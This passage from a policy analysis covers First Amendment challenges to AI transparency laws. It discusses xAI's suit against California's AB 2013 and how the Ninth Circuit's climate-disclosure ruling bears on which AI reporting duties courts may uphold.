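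Reports may still pile up unread, as many data-breach notices did in Britain. Fixed fields that software can sort would help, and so would sharing the results with people who can use them. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn from developers' assessments of internal use, because federal agencies may be the only ones able to act on it.

### Compelled speech

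A First Amendment challenge could undo more drafting work than any other objection, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. American courts usually allow a state to require factual statements about a product if the rule directly advances a substantial interest. If a court decides that a rule compels something other than commercial speech, it generally applies strict scrutiny. Most rules fail this test, which requires the state to prove a compelling interest and show that the rule is narrowly tailored to it.

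The developer xAI is making a trade-secret argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, and that the law is too vague. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

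Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, and it remains in force. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a win for xAI could bring down other current and future transparency laws. Not all free-speech advocates support xAI. The Knight Institute litigates for free expression, and its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in favour of greater transparency.

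A recent ruling by the same court suggests which disclosure requirements it may allow. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the 9 November decision, which concerned two California climate laws. The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It found two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One was to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which companies would largely have to estimate. The other was to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk, which the court saw as predictions and value judgments on a contested subject.

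The access trigger, the dates and the counts of test runs resemble a company's own emissions figures. A safety framework, an assessment of catastrophic risk, or a duty to judge whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is more like the climate-risk reports. The wording that is hardest to game may therefore also be the easiest to defend in court.

Even if reports were confidential, the duties that require more judgment would still be open to legal challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California probably couldn't make online businesses assess, in reports for the state, how their services might harm children. However, a court might find the government's interest in preventing mass casualties stronger than its interest in informing investors about the climate.

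In the climate case, the court also rejected the state's argument that the laws would prevent misleading speech, finding no evidence that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people. A legislature that wants to defend an AI reporting law on this ground should put documented cases of companies misleading people into the record before it votes.

The climate ruling is preliminary. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that either side may ask for a rehearing and that the lower court hasn't yet decided the merits. That court must decide whether the rule on suppliers' emissions can be separated from the rest of its statute. If it can't, California will probably lose the power to enforce the factual reporting too. Legislators drafting an AI law could make a similar loss less likely by putting the duty to report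 facts and the duty to assess risk in separate statutes.
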